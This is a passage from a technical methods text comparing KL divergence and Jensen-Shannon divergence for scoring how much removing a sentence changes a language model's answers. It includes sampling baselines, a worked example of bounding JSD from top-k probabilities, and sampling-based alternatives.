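The main text of the paper gives no reason for preferring KL, which is awkward to use with sampled answers. Suppose that without the thirteenth sentence, 60 of 100 continuations end in the answer 20 and 40 end in the answer 19, while with the sentence all 100 end in 19. KL is then infinite, because 20 never occurs among the continuations with the sentence. Adding 1 to every count makes KL 3.0 bits, and adding 0.01 makes it 7.0 bits, so the score depends heavily on an arbitrary correction. JSD needs no correction and is 0.396 bits.

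Sampling error also affects JSD. Two sets of 100 answers drawn from the same distribution will rarely match exactly, so their JSD will usually be above zero. If there are five possible answers, all fairly common, the JSD averages about 0.014 bits. A tester can estimate this baseline by combining the two sets, splitting the combined set in half at random many times, and computing the JSD between the halves each time.

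*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) raises two other objections to KL as a measure of importance. KL does not show whether a step moved the model towards the target answer or away from it, and shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate KL. Both objections apply equally to JSD. The paper contrasts KL with "advantage", which distinguishes the two directions, much as the signed fall does for a classifier.

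Bogdan and colleagues also made a comparison relevant to ARC-JSD. They blocked all attention to one sentence of a chain of thought and measured the KL divergence in the model's next-token predictions for each later sentence. They then compared this divergence with how often a later sentence's content reappeared when they resampled the earlier one. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

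Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention is meant to isolate direct effects, while resampling includes indirect ones. Even so, a sentence with a large effect on token probabilities may not have a large effect on what the model goes on to write.

### When a provider shows only the top few probabilities

ARC-JSD and the role measurements in IHDec need the complete next-token distribution, so Liu and colleagues limit their method to open-weight models. Some providers return only the most likely tokens and their probabilities. This is often enough for label words, if every label appears in the lists returned for both distributions. For other tokens, a tester can still calculate a range that contains the true JSD.

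The method is to treat each token that appears in both lists as a class of its own and put everything else into a remainder. Here is an invented example:

| Next token | With the sentence | Without it | Contribution to JSD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "two" | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.049 |
| "four" | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.087 |
| "six" | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| Remainder | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.004 to 0.080 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.140 to 0.216 |

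Treating the remainder as a single token gives its lowest possible contribution. The highest is half the sum of its probabilities before and after the removal, which would occur if the unlisted tokens in the two cases were completely different. If the ranges for two sentences do not overlap, their order is certain. Dropping the remainder and renormalising gives a single number that looks precise but has the same faults as in the label-word example.

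Scoring a whole answer is harder because the tester needs probabilities for an answer that already exists. If the provider reports probabilities only for newly generated tokens, the tester can submit the prompt with the first part of the answer attached, request one more token, and repeat for every position. An answer of 30 tokens and a context of 50 sentences would then take about 1,500 requests instead of 51. It is more practical to score only the first token, or the one token that states the fact in question.

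If the model's probabilities are unavailable, a tester can sample answers with and without the rationale and compare how often each answer occurs, as in *Thought Anchors*. An answer whose true probability is 0.80 will typically appear in 76 to 84 of 100 samples. This is enough to detect a reversed answer but not a shift of two or three percentage points. The sampling settings also have to match, because a lower temperature or a rule that discards unlikely tokens changes the distribution of answers even when no words are removed.
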